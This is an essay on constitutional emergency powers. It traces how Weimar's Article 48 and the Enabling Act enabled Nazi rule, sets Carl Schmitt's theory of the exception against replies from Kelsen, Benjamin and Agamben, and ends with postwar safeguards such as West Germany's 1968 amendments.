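The Reichstag could not revoke a decree while it was dissolved. The president could dissolve it under Article 25, and an election then had to follow within 60 days. *Der Reichspräsident in der Weimarer Verfassung* quotes the one restriction on this power, that he could use it "only once for the same reason". The restriction was weak because a president could usually find another reason.

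On 27 March 1930 the government of Hermann Müller, a coalition stretching from the Social Democrats to the moderate right, fell in a dispute over contributions to unemployment insurance. Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party, who had no majority. In July the Reichstag voted down Brüning's plan to cover the budget deficit, and on 16 July Hindenburg put it into force by decree. No president had previously used Article 48 to enact a bill that the Reichstag had just rejected.

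The Reichstag voted on 18 July, by 236 to 221, to revoke the decrees, and they lapsed, as the constitution required. But Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, and on 26 July he issued a new and broader decree on financial, economic and social emergencies. The next Reichstag did not meet until 13 October, so for 79 days there was no body with the right to revoke the new decree.

Contemporaries argued over whether this was legal. Archivportal-D, a catalogue of German archives, lists an opinion by Carl Schmitt from that month on whether the president could replace finance laws with decrees, and another by the jurist Richard Thoma on whether the decrees were constitutional. The Reichstag's index lists speeches from the last sittings before the dissolution about a development towards fascist dictatorship.

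The election of 14 September increased the Nazis' seats from 12 to 107. When the new Reichstag met, the Communists, the Nazis and the right-wing German National People's Party each moved to repeal the July decree, as the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen* shows. The Social Democrats had voted for revocation in July but now tolerated Brüning because they feared that another election would strengthen the Nazis again. The threat of dissolution was enough to protect later decrees.

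By September 1932 President Hindenburg no longer waited for the Reichstag to vote before dissolving it. His stated reason was that it might demand the repeal of his decree of 4 September. The deputies voted anyway, by 512 to 42, to withdraw confidence from the chancellor and revoke the decree. The government treated the vote as void because it had already presented the dissolution order. Some later constitutions forbid dissolution during an emergency, which would have prevented both manoeuvres.

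Decrees overtook ordinary laws within a year of Brüning's first use of the article.

| | 1930 | 1931 | 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrees under Article 48 | 5 | 44 | 60 |
| Ordinary laws | 98 | 34 | 5 |
| Days on which the Reichstag sat | 94 | 41 | 13 |

Counts differ slightly, and some accounts give 66 decrees for 1932. The totals understate the change, since one decree could alter taxes, wages and rents together. Chancellors now depended entirely on Hindenburg's confidence. He dropped Brüning in May 1932 for Franz von Papen, a conservative with almost no support in the Reichstag, and replaced Papen in December with General Kurt von Schleicher.

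### The removal of the Prussian government

Prussia was the largest German state, with about three fifths of the population and its own large police force. A coalition under the Social Democrat Otto Braun had governed it for most of the Republic's existence. After the state election of April 1932, no coalition had a majority, so Braun's ministers stayed on as caretakers.

On 20 July 1932 Hindenburg issued a decree under the first two paragraphs of Article 48. *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order*, translated by Tschentscher, made the chancellor, Papen, commissioner for Prussia. It empowered him to remove the Prussian ministers, take over the work of the state's prime minister and appoint others to run the ministries. The constitution required a countersignature as a check on the president, but Papen countersigned this decree himself, although it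 gave him these powers.

Papen's government argued that Prussia had failed in its duties and that public order was in danger. Street fighting among Nazis, Communists and police had indeed killed many people that summer, but Papen himself had lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force, in June. His commissioners soon removed officials loyal to the Republic, including 69 in the ministries.

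Braun's ministers challenged the decree in the State Court in Leipzig, which decided disputes between the states and the national government, rather than resist by force. Bavaria and Baden joined the case because they feared for their own independence. On 25 July the court refused to suspend the decree while the case was pending, so Papen controlled Prussia for three months before the court ruled.

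The court gave its judgment on 25 October. *Der Leipziger Spruch* (1932), which printed the court's reasons at length in the small-town newspaper *Kemberger Zeitung*, reports that the judges rejected the argument based on the first paragraph of Article 48. They found that misconduct by subordinate officials did not amount to a breach of duty by the state of Prussia, and that the interior minister, Carl Severing, had not criticised the national government so strongly as to breach the state's duty of loyalty.

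The judges accepted the argument from the second paragraph of Article 48. They held that the decree was obviously issued during serious disorder, and that the president could reasonably conclude that all the power of the national and Prussian governments should be in the same hands, even if the national government's own policies had partly caused the danger. The commissioner could temporarily take over the ministers' powers, but he could not permanently dismiss them. The ministers kept the right to represent Prussia in the Reichstag, before the state parliament, in dealings with other states, and in the Reichsrat, the national chamber of state governments. Giving the commissioner Prussia's votes in the Reichsrat would have weakened every other state's position against the national government.

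The court also declined to say in general what Article 48 could never permit, because it regarded the states' interest in an answer as political. Carl Schmitt, one of the national government's advocates, had told the judges in his closing statement that supposedly formal points, such as who represented Prussia, were highly political. He later published the statement in *Prussia contra Reich*.

Both sides claimed victory. The *Kemberger Zeitung* thought the ruling unworkable because a representative of Severing might tell the state parliament the opposite of what the commissioner's deputy, Franz Bracht, had ordered local officials to do an hour earlier. In practice the commissioners won, since they controlled the police and the ministries. *October 1932*, a chronology of the Republic, calls the ruling a de facto validation of the coup.

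The judgment did set limits, and even if the court had ruled entirely for Braun, it might not have been able to put him back in office. But the judges accepted the government's account of what was necessary almost without examining it, and their most important limit lasted only until 6 February 1933, when Hindenburg issued another decree giving the commissioners the powers the court had left to Braun's ministers. By then Hermann Göring, one of Hitler's closest associates, was running the Prussian interior ministry as a commissioner. He took over a police force that Papen had already removed from Social Democratic control.

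### The Reichstag Fire Decree

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, in a coalition of Nazis and conservatives. The next day, according to cabinet minutes that Morsey reprints, Papen, now vice-chancellor, proposed deciding at once that the coming election would be the last and that Germany would never return to parliamentary government. Hitler agreed to both. This was four weeks before the Reichstag fire, which the government used to justify suspending civil liberties.

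On the night of 27 February a fire gutted the Reichstag building. Police arrested a Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, inside. Historians still dispute whether he acted alone, but the government at once announced a Communist uprising. Hindenburg signed the Decree for the Protection of People and State the following day, under the second paragraph of Article 48.

The first section of the Reichstag Fire Decree suspended all seven of the rights listed in Article 48 "until further notice". The right to personal liberty had entitled prisoners to learn by the next day who had ordered their arrest and why, and to object. With that right suspended, police could hold people for months without bringing them before a judge. The preamble mentioned only Communist violence, but the first section did not limit the suspension to Communists, and the government soon arrested Social Democrats and others.

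The second section let the national government take over a state's powers if the state failed to restore order. The takeover of Prussia in 1932 had required the president to sign a specific decree, but Hitler's cabinet could now decide for itself that a state had failed. Within days of the March election, it had installed commissioners in the states that the Nazis did not yet control. Other sections introduced heavy penalties, including death for arson and armed rioting.

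The Reichstag still had the legal power to veto the decree, but Hindenburg had dissolved it on 1 February, so no parliament was sitting when he signed. After a campaign in which police and the SA arrested opponents and closed newspapers, the Nazis and their conservative allies won 341 of 647 seats on 5 March. The new Reichstag never demanded repeal. Morsey describes the decree as the real constitution of the Nazi state, because it created the permanent state of emergency on which the police relied.

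Morsey counts 20 presidential decrees under Article 48 between 30 January and 23 March 1933. That is more than twice the rate of 1932.

### The Enabling Act

Hitler still needed Hindenburg's signature for every decree until the Enabling Act of March 1933 removed that requirement. The Reichstag passed the act as a constitutional amendment under Article 76, though it is often described as a use of Article 48. An amendment required two thirds of all members to be present and two thirds of those present to vote for it. The wording of the act's official title, a law to relieve the distress of people and Reich, came from an enabling act of December 1923.

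According to the minutes, the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, calculated on 15 March that 432 of the 647 deputies had to attend, or 378 if the government cancelled the Communists' 81 seats. He preferred to leave the seats formally in place and keep the Communists away. He had said in a speech on 9 March that more useful work in concentration camps would prevent them from attending. Göring proposed telling the Centre Party that the government would dismiss all Centre members from the civil service unless the party agreed. The government parties also changed the Reichstag's rules so that missing deputies could count as present, in case the opposition tried to prevent a vote by staying away.

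The Reichstag met on 23 March in an opera house, with SA and SS men inside. None of the Communists could attend. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 94 came, and police had arrested most of the rest or driven them abroad. Otto Wels spoke against the bill for the Social Democrats, and all 94 voted no. The other parties voted yes, and the bill passed 444 to 94.

With 538 deputies voting, the Act needed 359 votes, and the government parties had 341. If the Centre Party's 72 deputies and the 19 from its Bavarian sister party had voted no, the Act would have received 353 votes and failed by six. With their support, it would have passed even if all 81 Communists and all 120 Social Democrats had been there to vote no, because 444 votes would still have been just over two thirds. The Catholic parties' votes therefore decided the result, rather than the exclusion of the Communists alone. Hitler obtained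 those votes through fear and promises, including assurances about the churches that he did not keep.

The differences from Article 48 were large.

| | Article 48 | Enabling Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the rules | President, with a minister's countersignature | Cabinet alone |
| Departures from the constitution | Seven listed rights | Almost any provision |
| Parliament's veto | Yes | No |
| Time limit | None | 1 April 1937, or a change of government |

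A sunset clause is useful only if the body that votes on renewal is free to refuse. Unlike Article 48, the Enabling Act had such a clause, but a Reichstag made up only of Nazis and their guests extended the Act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

The constitutionality of the Enabling Act is open to serious doubt, although Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's new propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that the Nazis were now masters of the Reich constitutionally too. The government had locked up or driven out elected members of the Reichstag. The Act also needed the approval of the Reichsrat, where commissioners had taken over the Prussian government's representation by 23 March. The Leipzig court had ruled only five months earlier that a commissioner could not do this.

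### Did Article 48 destroy the Republic?

Many accounts give Article 48 a leading role in the Republic's end. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* calls it fundamental to Hitler's rise to power. In *Teoria sytuacjonizmu w zastosowaniu. Prusy i Rzesza przed Trybunałem Państwa*, Ochmański regards the removal of the Prussian government as a coup that completed the Republic's collapse six months before Hitler became chancellor. The historian Karl Dietrich Bracher argued in the 1950s that Brüning's government by decree was the first stage of the Republic's dissolution. He also held that the decrees of early 1933 created the conditions of power that let Hitler get the Enabling Act through the Reichstag.

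Bracher's contemporary Werner Conze argued instead that the parties had already failed by 1930 and that Brüning was trying to save the state. On this view, Article 48 prolonged the Republic. Government by decree did keep the budget and the banks going through the worst of the depression, and Brüning's government lasted more than two years when no coalition was available to replace it. But he used the decrees to cut wages and benefits while unemployment rose to about six million, which probably helped the parties that wanted to abolish the Republic.

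Other historians look first to the Reichstag. Timm (1952), in *Die deutsche Sozialpolitik und der Bruch der Großen Koalition im März 1930*, treats the fall of Müller's coalition as the decisive break. She argues that no democratic majority could be formed afterwards and that economic trouble pushed Brüning further and further into rule by decree. Mommsen (1973) describes a longer decline, in which governments steadily lost support, even among their own parties' deputies, and civil servants gained influence as a result.

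This explanation is strongest for 1932. After the July election, the Nazis and Communists together held 319 of 608 seats. They could bring down any government but would never have formed one together, so a chancellor who respected every vote to revoke a decree could hardly have governed. West Germany's 1949 constitution addressed this problem by allowing parliament to remove a chancellor only if it elects a successor at the same time.

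The argument that Article 48 was needed because the Reichstag had no majority is weaker for July 1930. Brüning lost the vote on his decrees by 15, so eight deputies changing sides would have saved them, and his government had not seriously tried to negotiate. Because the president could issue decrees under Article 48 and dissolve the Reichstag under Article 25, Brüning had less reason to bargain with the Social Democrats than Müller's ministers had had. The missing majority was therefore partly a result of the emergency powers. Hindenburg protected the decrees by dissolving a Reichstag that could have sat until 1932. The election that followed brought in 107 Nazis, which made a majority much harder to find.

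## Carl Schmitt's theory of the exception and the replies to it

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985), one of the lawyers who defended the takeover of Prussia in court at Leipzig, produced the best-known modern theory of emergency power. He argued that no constitution can fully control what happens in an extreme crisis, and that whoever decides when such a crisis exists holds the highest authority in the state. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Many people who detest his politics still argue with his theory because he was right that legislators face the difficulty of writing emergency rules before they know what the emergencies will be.

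Schmitt had first-hand experience of emergency rule. During the First World War he worked in the army office in Munich that administered martial law, and he was still there when revolutionaries proclaimed a soviet republic in the city in April 1919.

### Two kinds of dictatorship

Schmitt's historical study *Dictatorship* (1921) defines a dictator by his task. A dictator sets legal limits aside to achieve a particular result, usually the defeat of an enemy, and the situation determines what he may do, much as an attack determines what counts as self-defence. An absolute king is therefore not a dictator, because governing in general is not a task that anyone can finish. Schmitt adds in the preface that a dictatorship must aim to make itself unnecessary, and that one without a concrete goal is "an arbitrary despotism".

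In a commissarial dictatorship, an existing authority gives someone exceptional power to defend the existing constitution. Schmitt's examples include the early Roman dictators and the eleven major-generals of Oliver Cromwell, who ruled England after its civil war. Cromwell put the major-generals in charge of districts in the 1650s, and on his authority they disarmed his opponents, arrested suspects and collected a special tax from royalists. Schmitt credits Abraham Lincoln with the classic defence of such power, that temporarily suspending the constitution may be the only way to save it. On this view, the constitution remains valid while part of it is suspended.

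A sovereign dictatorship seeks to remove the whole existing order. It cannot base its authority on the old constitution, which it rejects, or on the new one, which does not yet exist. Schmitt found a basis for that authority in the work of Emmanuel Sieyès, a theorist of the French Revolution. Sieyès held that the people have a constituent power to make constitutions, and that no constitution can bind this power. A sovereign dictator claims to act for the people until they can use that power themselves.

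Schmitt's main example of sovereign dictatorship is the National Convention, the French revolutionary assembly that met in September 1792 to draft a constitution. Its task was complete when voters approved the draft in 1793. But that October the Convention declared that the government would be "revolutionary" until peace came, and the new constitution never took effect. Neither the Convention's mandate nor the constitution allowed for this, so the Convention could only appeal to the people, who had approved the constitution it was shelving. Schmitt's 1926 article on dictatorship adds two milder cases, the French National Assembly of 1848 and the Weimar assembly of 1919 before it finished its constitution. A sovereign dictatorship in his sense can therefore be brief and end in a democracy.

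Cromwell fits neither type. He had great power and dissolved several parliaments, but he said his authority came from God. Schmitt calls him a sovereign rather than a sovereign dictator because he did not claim to be carrying out a task for the people.

The distinction is useful but hard to apply during an emergency, since a government that intends to replace the constitution will usually claim to be defending it. Hitler's government suspended civil liberties in 1933 under a constitutional article that Schmitt classed as commissarial. It is also uncertain when a sovereign dictatorship will end. The 1926 article concedes that when a revolutionary party seizes power in the name of the people's true will, the party itself decides when the people are free enough to express it. An outside observer can judge better from institutions than from declared aims, by checking whether the elections, courts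 and offices that existed before the emergency still work and could still remove the person in charge.

### The argument of *Political Theology*

Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He uses "exception" to mean a danger to the state that the law could not describe in advance, and he says that most police measures and emergency decrees do not qualify.

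1. Legal rules presuppose a normal situation. No rule can apply to chaos.
2. Nobody can list in advance every emergency that might threaten a state, or every measure that might be needed to end it.
3. A rule therefore cannot settle whether an extreme emergency exists. Someone has to decide.
4. A rule cannot settle what to do about it either. The most a constitution can do is to name the person who may act, and that person's powers must be unlimited.
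5. If no other body can check this person, he decides both whether there is an emergency and how to end it, and he may suspend the whole constitution. He is the sovereign.

Schmitt concludes that every legal order rests on a decision, not a rule. He took the idea partly from Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French jurist who made sovereignty a central concept of political theory. Bodin thought it absurd that a prince should have to consult a senate or the people before suspending a law in an emergency, because then sometimes the prince would rule and sometimes the people. Schmitt praised him for settling the matter by making sovereignty indivisible.

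Article 48 fitted this theory awkwardly, because the president declared the exception but the Reichstag could revoke his measures. Schmitt saw the Reichstag's control as a typical liberal attempt to avoid the question of sovereignty by dividing powers. He wrote that the article's powers were unlimited and that, without the Reichstag's check, they would have made the president sovereign, just as a similar emergency clause in the restored French monarchy's charter had made the king sovereign.

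Schmitt read the second paragraph of Article 48 unusually broadly. One sentence let the president take necessary measures, and the next let him suspend seven listed rights. George Schwab, who translated *Political Theology* and wrote a sympathetic introduction to it, explains that Schmitt traced the two sentences to different drafting committees. Schmitt inferred that the list limited only which rights the president could suspend, and left him free to take other kinds of measures. The great majority of constitutional lawyers disagreed and read the list as a limit on everything the president did under the paragraph. Even Schmitt thought that Article 48 required the president to leave a minimum of the constitution's institutions in place, which is hard to reconcile with calling the president's power unlimited.

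### Where the argument breaks

The first step in Schmitt's argument is true of extreme cases. A court cannot enforce building contracts in a city where two armies are fighting. But his argument requires a situation in which almost no rule can operate, and most emergencies leave most of the law working. In most countries that declared an emergency over COVID-19, people still paid taxes, inherited property and went to prison for theft.

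The second step is sound within limits. Legislators cannot list all future dangers, and any list of permitted measures may prove too short. They can still name measures they will not allow in any emergency, as the human rights treaties do with torture and slavery. They can also forbid steps that are more likely to entrench a government than to end a crisis, such as dissolving the legislature. These bans may do harm in some unforeseen case, but a legislature can reasonably accept that risk.

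Schmitt's third step overlooks rules about who may decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* points out that legal systems contain such rules as well as rules about what the decision should be. A supreme court's judgment binds the parties even when it is wrong, yet few would infer that the court stands above the law. Similarly, a constitution can authorise a body to declare an emergency even if it cannot dictate what that body decides. Schmitt would reply that even these rules work only in normal conditions. The encyclopedia also objects that in many modern democracies nobody could in fact suspend the entire law, and these countries plainly have legal orders, even if they may be badly prepared for a catastrophe.

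The most serious mistake is in the fourth and fifth steps. Even if nobody can foresee a danger, it does not follow that one person must both declare the emergency and deal with it, or that his powers must be unlimited. A constitution can leave the grounds for a declaration open while fixing how long the powers last and who can end them. Rome separated the power to declare an emergency from the power to act in it, and South Korea separates the power to declare martial law from the power to end it. Such a division is workable, although Bodin thought it would be absurd, and one can describe it without identifying any one person or body as sovereign.

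Schmitt concedes that if mutual control, a time limit or a list of powers could confine emergency measures, the question of sovereignty would become "less significant", though it would not disappear. Making it less significant may be enough for someone designing a constitution.

Schmitt's best response is that limits hold only while people respect them. In the worst case, the president ignores the Assembly and the outcome depends on whom the soldiers obey. This has certainly happened, and no constitutional text can rule it out. But this response changes the theory from a claim about legal authority to a prediction about force, and Schmitt himself refused to define sovereignty by force. He cited Rousseau's remark that a robber's pistol is also a kind of power, and agreed that power alone proves nothing in law. Legal limits also affect the outcome, because officers and officials who know that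 an order is unlawful have a reason to refuse it and some hope that others will refuse too.

Limiting emergency powers still leaves the risk that a disaster will one day require more than those powers allow. Schmitt was right about this risk, but he gave much less attention to the opposite one, that someone with unlimited powers would misjudge the danger or invent it.

### The president as guardian

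In the last years of the Weimar Republic, Schmitt applied his theory to the question of who should protect the constitution. His answer depended partly on a distinction between the constitution and its text. He believed that every constitution contains a core of fundamental decisions by the people, which no majority may change, even through the amendment procedure. *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship* stresses that he defended this core in the name of democracy and popular sovereignty rather than individual rights. The text of the Weimar constitution did not mention any such limit on amendment, but if the limit existed, someone had to enforce it.

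Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who had helped draft his country's 1920 constitution and served on its constitutional court, argued in a 1928 lecture that a court should guard the constitution. *Dispute over the Guardian of the Constitution* (Górnisiewicz, 2021) reconstructs his reasoning. In Kelsen's view, law forms a hierarchy in which each level authorises the one below, so a parliament that passes a statute is applying the constitution, much as a judge who decides a case is applying a statute. Since people already accept that someone must check whether officials and lower courts have followed the law, they should also accept an independent check on parliament and the government. Kelsen argued that if nobody can annul an unconstitutional statute, the constitution is not fully binding.

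Schmitt answered in *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931). He argued that constitutional clauses are often so vague that reasonable people disagree about them, so a court that enforced them would be making political choices while pretending to apply the law. This would draw the courts into politics and damage their standing. He did not trust parliament either. It had represented society against the monarch in the nineteenth century, but now party majorities used it to pursue their own interests.

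That left the president, whom the whole people elected. Schmitt modelled the role on a theory of Benjamin Constant, an early nineteenth-century French liberal who described a constitutional monarch as a neutral power that stands above ministers and parliament and settles their conflicts. Dotti finds in *La cuestión del poder neutral en Schmitt* that this idea was important to Schmitt's understanding of the presidency throughout the 1920s and up to 1933.

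### Kelsen's answer

Kelsen replied later in 1931 with *Who Ought to Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* Vinx, in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, an English edition of the debate, calls it one of the most incisive criticisms of Schmitt's constitutional theory ever written. Kelsen's central point was that no one should be judge in his own cause. A constitution exists to limit power, and the bodies most able to break it are those that hold power under it. The president and his ministers were issuing decrees under Article 48, and Schmitt proposed to let the president decide whether those decrees were lawful, which was among the most important constitutional questions in Germany.

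Kelsen also denied that courts and politics are as separate as Schmitt supposed. Almost every judgment involves some discretion, because statutes are vague too. A constitutional judge usually has more discretion than a judge in a contract dispute, but only in degree. If vagueness were a reason to keep a question from the courts, judges would have to give up much of their ordinary work. Kelsen preferred to make dangerously vague clauses more precise.

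Kelsen thought that Schmitt's claim of presidential neutrality revived a myth of monarchy. Constant's theory had been implausible even for kings, who held real power and had interests of their own. It was less plausible still for a president, who owed his election to political parties. Hindenburg had won in 1925 as the candidate of the right. A judge can also be partisan, but at least did not issue the decree under review.

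Both men applied their views to the Prussian case. Schmitt maintained that the court should not review the substance of the president's decree at all. Kelsen thought the judges had been too timid, because they appeared to regard part of the decree as unconstitutional but left its practical effects in place. He attributed this to undue deference to the president, who was also responsible for carrying out the court's judgments, and argued that a proper constitutional court could have avoided such a confused result.

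Kelsen's case is weakest on enforcement. A stronger court could have annulled the decree, but it would still have needed somebody to return control of the Prussian police to Braun's ministers. Kelsen lost his own seat on Austria's Constitutional Court after a constitutional reform in 1929, and in May 1933 the Austrian government paralysed the court with a decree based on a wartime economic law of 1917. A court can identify a breach of the constitution and give opponents of the breach a strong argument, but it cannot defend itself against a government that has stopped obeying the law. Kelsen's objection to Schmitt still holds, because a president who reviews his own decrees will not even identify the breach.

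### From the "equal chance" to the killings of 1934

Schmitt's *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932) attacked the idea that a law is legitimate simply because a majority passed it by the correct procedure. He argued that lawmaking by majority works only if every party has an equal chance to win power and will let the others compete afterwards. A party hostile to the constitution could win a majority legally and then deny its rivals that chance. He concluded that only parties committed to preserving the constitutional order should have an equal chance to win power.

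In the same book, Schmitt noted that whoever lawfully holds office gains an advantage beyond the powers the law grants. The officeholder interprets vague terms such as "public order" and "danger", and officials presume his orders are legal and carry them out at once, even if a court might later annul them. The takeover of Prussia followed this pattern closely, because the court ruled only after Papen's commissioners were firmly in control.

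Schmitt's remedy was therefore odd, because it relied still more on the president, who had more of this advantage than anyone else. He identified three "extraordinary lawgivers" that competed with the Reichstag: the president, the people voting in referendums, and the constitution's own guarantees of substantive rights. Schwab reads the book as an attempt to save the Republic by keeping both Nazis and Communists out of power. Schmitt's warning about legal revolution was accurate, but the government he represented at Leipzig was seeking Nazi support, and it used the president's powers against ministers who supported the Republic.

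Schmitt had not backed the Nazis before Hitler became chancellor, but he quickly became one of the regime's leading lawyers. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, SS men and police killed at least 85 people on Hitler's orders. The dead included Ernst Röhm, the SA's leader, and Schleicher, a former chancellor whose advisers Schmitt had helped in 1932. Hitler said he had stopped a plot, and on 3 July his cabinet passed a law declaring the killings lawful as emergency defence of the state.

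In August Schmitt published the article "The Führer Protects the Law", arguing that in a moment of danger a true leader is also the supreme judge and creates law directly by acting. On this account the killings needed no authorisation and no court could review them. Hitler had decided that there was an emergency, chosen the response, carried it out and approved it afterwards.

Schmitt's 1934 article went further than *Political Theology* (1922) by describing the leader's power to judge as a permanent feature of the state. In the earlier book, the sovereign suspended the law to restore normal conditions, in which ordinary rules and courts would work again. But the earlier theory had given Schmitt no means of objecting, because if the sovereign alone decides whether a danger exists, nobody else is entitled to say that there was no plot.

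### Benjamin, Agamben and the permanent exception

The German critic Walter Benjamin, a Jewish Marxist, reversed Schmitt's idea. He had written to Schmitt in 1930 to acknowledge Schmitt's influence on his study of baroque drama. In 1940, in exile in France and a few months before his death, Benjamin wrote *On the Concept of History*, a set of short theses. The eighth states that the tradition of the oppressed teaches us that the state of emergency in which we live "is not the exception but the rule".

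Benjamin thought that people without power had always lived with arbitrary violence, not just in the seven years that German emergency law had lasted. In his view, those who were astonished that fascism was "still" possible in the twentieth century falsely believed in steady progress. He wanted to bring about a "real" state of emergency, by which he meant a revolutionary break with that history. The thesis is a good corrective to Schmitt's assumption that the normal situation is peaceful and orderly for everyone, but it is not a finding about constitutions and offers no way to tell a better emergency law from a worse one.

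The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben developed Schmitt's thesis into a theory of modern government in *State of Exception* (2003). He argues that the state of exception has become the dominant way of governing, in democracies as well as dictatorships. His evidence includes the growth of executive decrees in Europe during and after the First World War, and President George W. Bush's order of November 2001, which authorised the indefinite detention of foreigners suspected of terrorism. In Agamben's view, these detainees were neither prisoners of war nor accused criminals, and the law applied to them only by withdrawing its protection.

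Agamben rejects Schmitt's attempt to keep the exception within the legal order. He thinks the better Roman model is the *iustitium*, a suspension of public business and law in a crisis, rather than the dictatorship. A dictator received power from the law, whereas a *iustitium* created a gap in the law in which a citizen's acts were neither legal nor illegal. Agamben describes emergency power today as a similar gap, in which officials' commands have the force of law without being law. He also doubts that anyone can reliably separate emergency measures that protect a democracy from those that destroy it, since the measures are often the same.

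The history of Article 48, which served both Ebert and Hitler, gives this some support. Agamben is also right that governments can make an exceptional power routine. Italian cabinets, for example, regularly legislate by decree, although the constitution reserves this power for extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency.

But his theory does not distinguish limited emergencies from unlimited ones. An Italian decree lapses after 60 days unless parliament converts it into law. Hamburg's newspaper bans under Article 48 mostly expired within two weeks, whereas the Reichstag Fire Decree had no end date and soon no independent body could revoke it. Treating all three as part of one permanent exception ignores the time limits and vetoes that determined how much harm each could do.

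Agamben could reply that limits give people false confidence, and that a government can remove them when it chooses. That is sometimes true, but it makes it important to ask when limits hold and when they fail, which his theory discourages. Although their positions are opposed, he and Schmitt make a similar mistake by treating the emergency without limits as the one that reveals what all the others really are. Schmitt concluded that liberals should accept a sovereign, and Agamben that the liberal state already resembles what it claims to oppose.

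### What survives without the politics

Scholars disagree about whether Schmitt's theory can be separated from his Nazism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one group regards his Weimar writings as a separable and valuable analysis of what a liberal constitution needs to function. Others find a continuity between his ideas of law and democracy and fascist ideology. There is a strong case, according to the encyclopedia, that his hostility to liberalism and his fervent antisemitism disposed him to support the regime, and that ambition alone does not explain his support. Schwab, who generally defends Schmitt, records in a note that when Schmitt reissued *Political Theology* under the Nazis, he cut favourable references to Erich Kaufmann, a former friend who was Jewish.

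Whether one can accept Schmitt's theory without sharing his political aims depends on the part of the theory. One can accept, without sharing any of those aims, that emergencies are impossible to list, that somebody must judge whether one exists, and that this judgment carries great power. Liberal constitution-makers can ask, as Schmitt did, who will declare an emergency. They can also use his distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship and his account of the advantages of holding office.

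Schmitt's demand for a single, undivided decision-maker is much harder to separate from his politics. It depends on his belief that a people must have one political identity and one will, which somebody can express on its behalf, and does not follow from the impossibility of foreseeing dangers. In a divided society, groups disagree about what a normal situation would look like, so a sovereign who restores "normality" must impose one group's version on the rest, if necessary by force. Schmitt accepted this consequence. Anyone who expects lasting disagreement among citizens has good reason to divide the power to decide. The American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have drawn on Schmitt to defend a strong executive, but they try to do without his idea of a unified people.

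Schmitt's early work also provides a standard for judging his later conduct. In 1921 he wrote that a dictatorship must aim at a concrete result and make itself unnecessary. By 1934 he was defending a ruler who had no task that anyone else could declare finished.

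## Emergency rules written after 1945

Constitution-makers after the Second World War had seen how Article 48 of the Weimar constitution failed. They generally kept emergency powers but gave parliaments and courts more control over them. European governments also agreed to let international judges review their use of these powers.

### Rossiter's eleven conditions

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), Rossiter compared how Germany, France, Britain and the United States had governed themselves in crises. He argued that democratic government is complicated and designed for peaceful conditions, so it may be unable to handle a great crisis. He thought the government must then take more power and leave citizens with fewer rights until the danger has passed, and that its only legitimate aims are to preserve the country's independence, existing constitution and people's liberties. This is close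 to what Schmitt called commissarial dictatorship.

Rossiter thought the two world wars had proved that a democracy could use sweeping emergency powers and survive, since Britain and the United States had done so. But he also found that emergency powers had always left the state permanently stronger. He proposed eleven conditions to limit this danger, and they fit the five questions fairly well.

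| Question | Rossiter's conditions |
|---|---|
| Who declares | The emergency must be necessary to save the state and its constitution; nobody may appoint himself |
| Who holds the powers | People representing every group that wants to defend the constitution |
| What they may do | Only what has a legal basis; no more than the crisis requires; nothing permanent |
| How it ends | Provision for the end at the start; somebody else decides when; no extension beyond the crisis; as full a return as possible to earlier conditions |
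| Who reviews | Officials answer afterwards for everything they did |

Rossiter expected legislatures to enforce these conditions, because executives usually ask for more power than they need and he thought courts could not stop them. So he wanted the legislature to stay in session throughout any long emergency. But he conceded that a legislature with a solid, disciplined government majority can hardly make an independent decision.

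He also made a large exception to his rule against self-appointment. He wanted to leave the American president's inherent emergency power intact because Lincoln had no alternative to acting on his own judgment in 1861, but most leaders who give themselves emergency powers will also claim they had no alternative.

### West Germany's amendments of 1968

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, gave the executive no general power to issue emergency decrees. *Imminent danger!*, published by the Fritz Bauer Forum, criticizes the later amendment drafts. It calls the omission deliberate and mocks lawyers' "horror of the loophole". However, as Hillgruber (2021) explains in *Die Notstandsverfassung von 1968*, the United States, Britain and France kept the right to protect their troops in West Germany, even against serious public disorder, until German law provided adequate powers. No German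 institution controlled how they used this right.

In 1960 the interior minister, Gerhard Schröder (no relation to the later chancellor), proposed letting the government issue decrees with the force of law once the Bundestag, the elected lower house, had declared an emergency. He called an emergency "the hour of the executive". Every parliamentary group rejected the draft because it pushed parliament aside. A second draft, in 1962, introduced a small emergency parliament, and the Bundestag's legal committee spent 38 meetings strengthening it.

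Trade unions and students feared a new Enabling Act, and tens of thousands of people marched on Bonn in May 1968. The Bundestag passed the amendments later that month. Ulrich Preuß, a protester who became a constitutional lawyer, has called the final version relatively harmless and partly credited the protests for that. Hillgruber regards much of the protest as demagogy. His account of the drafts suggests that members of parliament had made the most important changes by 1965, before the largest protests.

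The most detailed rules concern a "state of defence", which requires an armed attack on Germany or the imminent threat of one. Under the Basic Law (English text from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection), the government must apply for the declaration. The Bundestag must then approve it by two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all members, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, must consent.

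If the Bundestag cannot meet, a 48-member Joint Committee takes over the work of both chambers. Under Article 53a of the Basic Law, two thirds of its members come from the Bundestag, in proportion to party strength, and one third from the Bundesrat. The members from the Bundestag may not be federal ministers, and the states may not instruct the members from the Bundesrat. The committee can pass laws but cannot amend or suspend the constitution, and its laws lapse no later than six months after the state of defence ends. The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent, can repeal them sooner and can end the state of defence at any time.

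Several rules respond directly to Weimar. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence, so a chancellor could not escape a vote as Brüning did in July 1930. If the Bundestag's term would expire during that period, it continues until six months after the state of defence ends. The Federal Constitutional Court keeps all its functions, and the Joint Committee can change the law governing the court only to the extent the court agrees is necessary.

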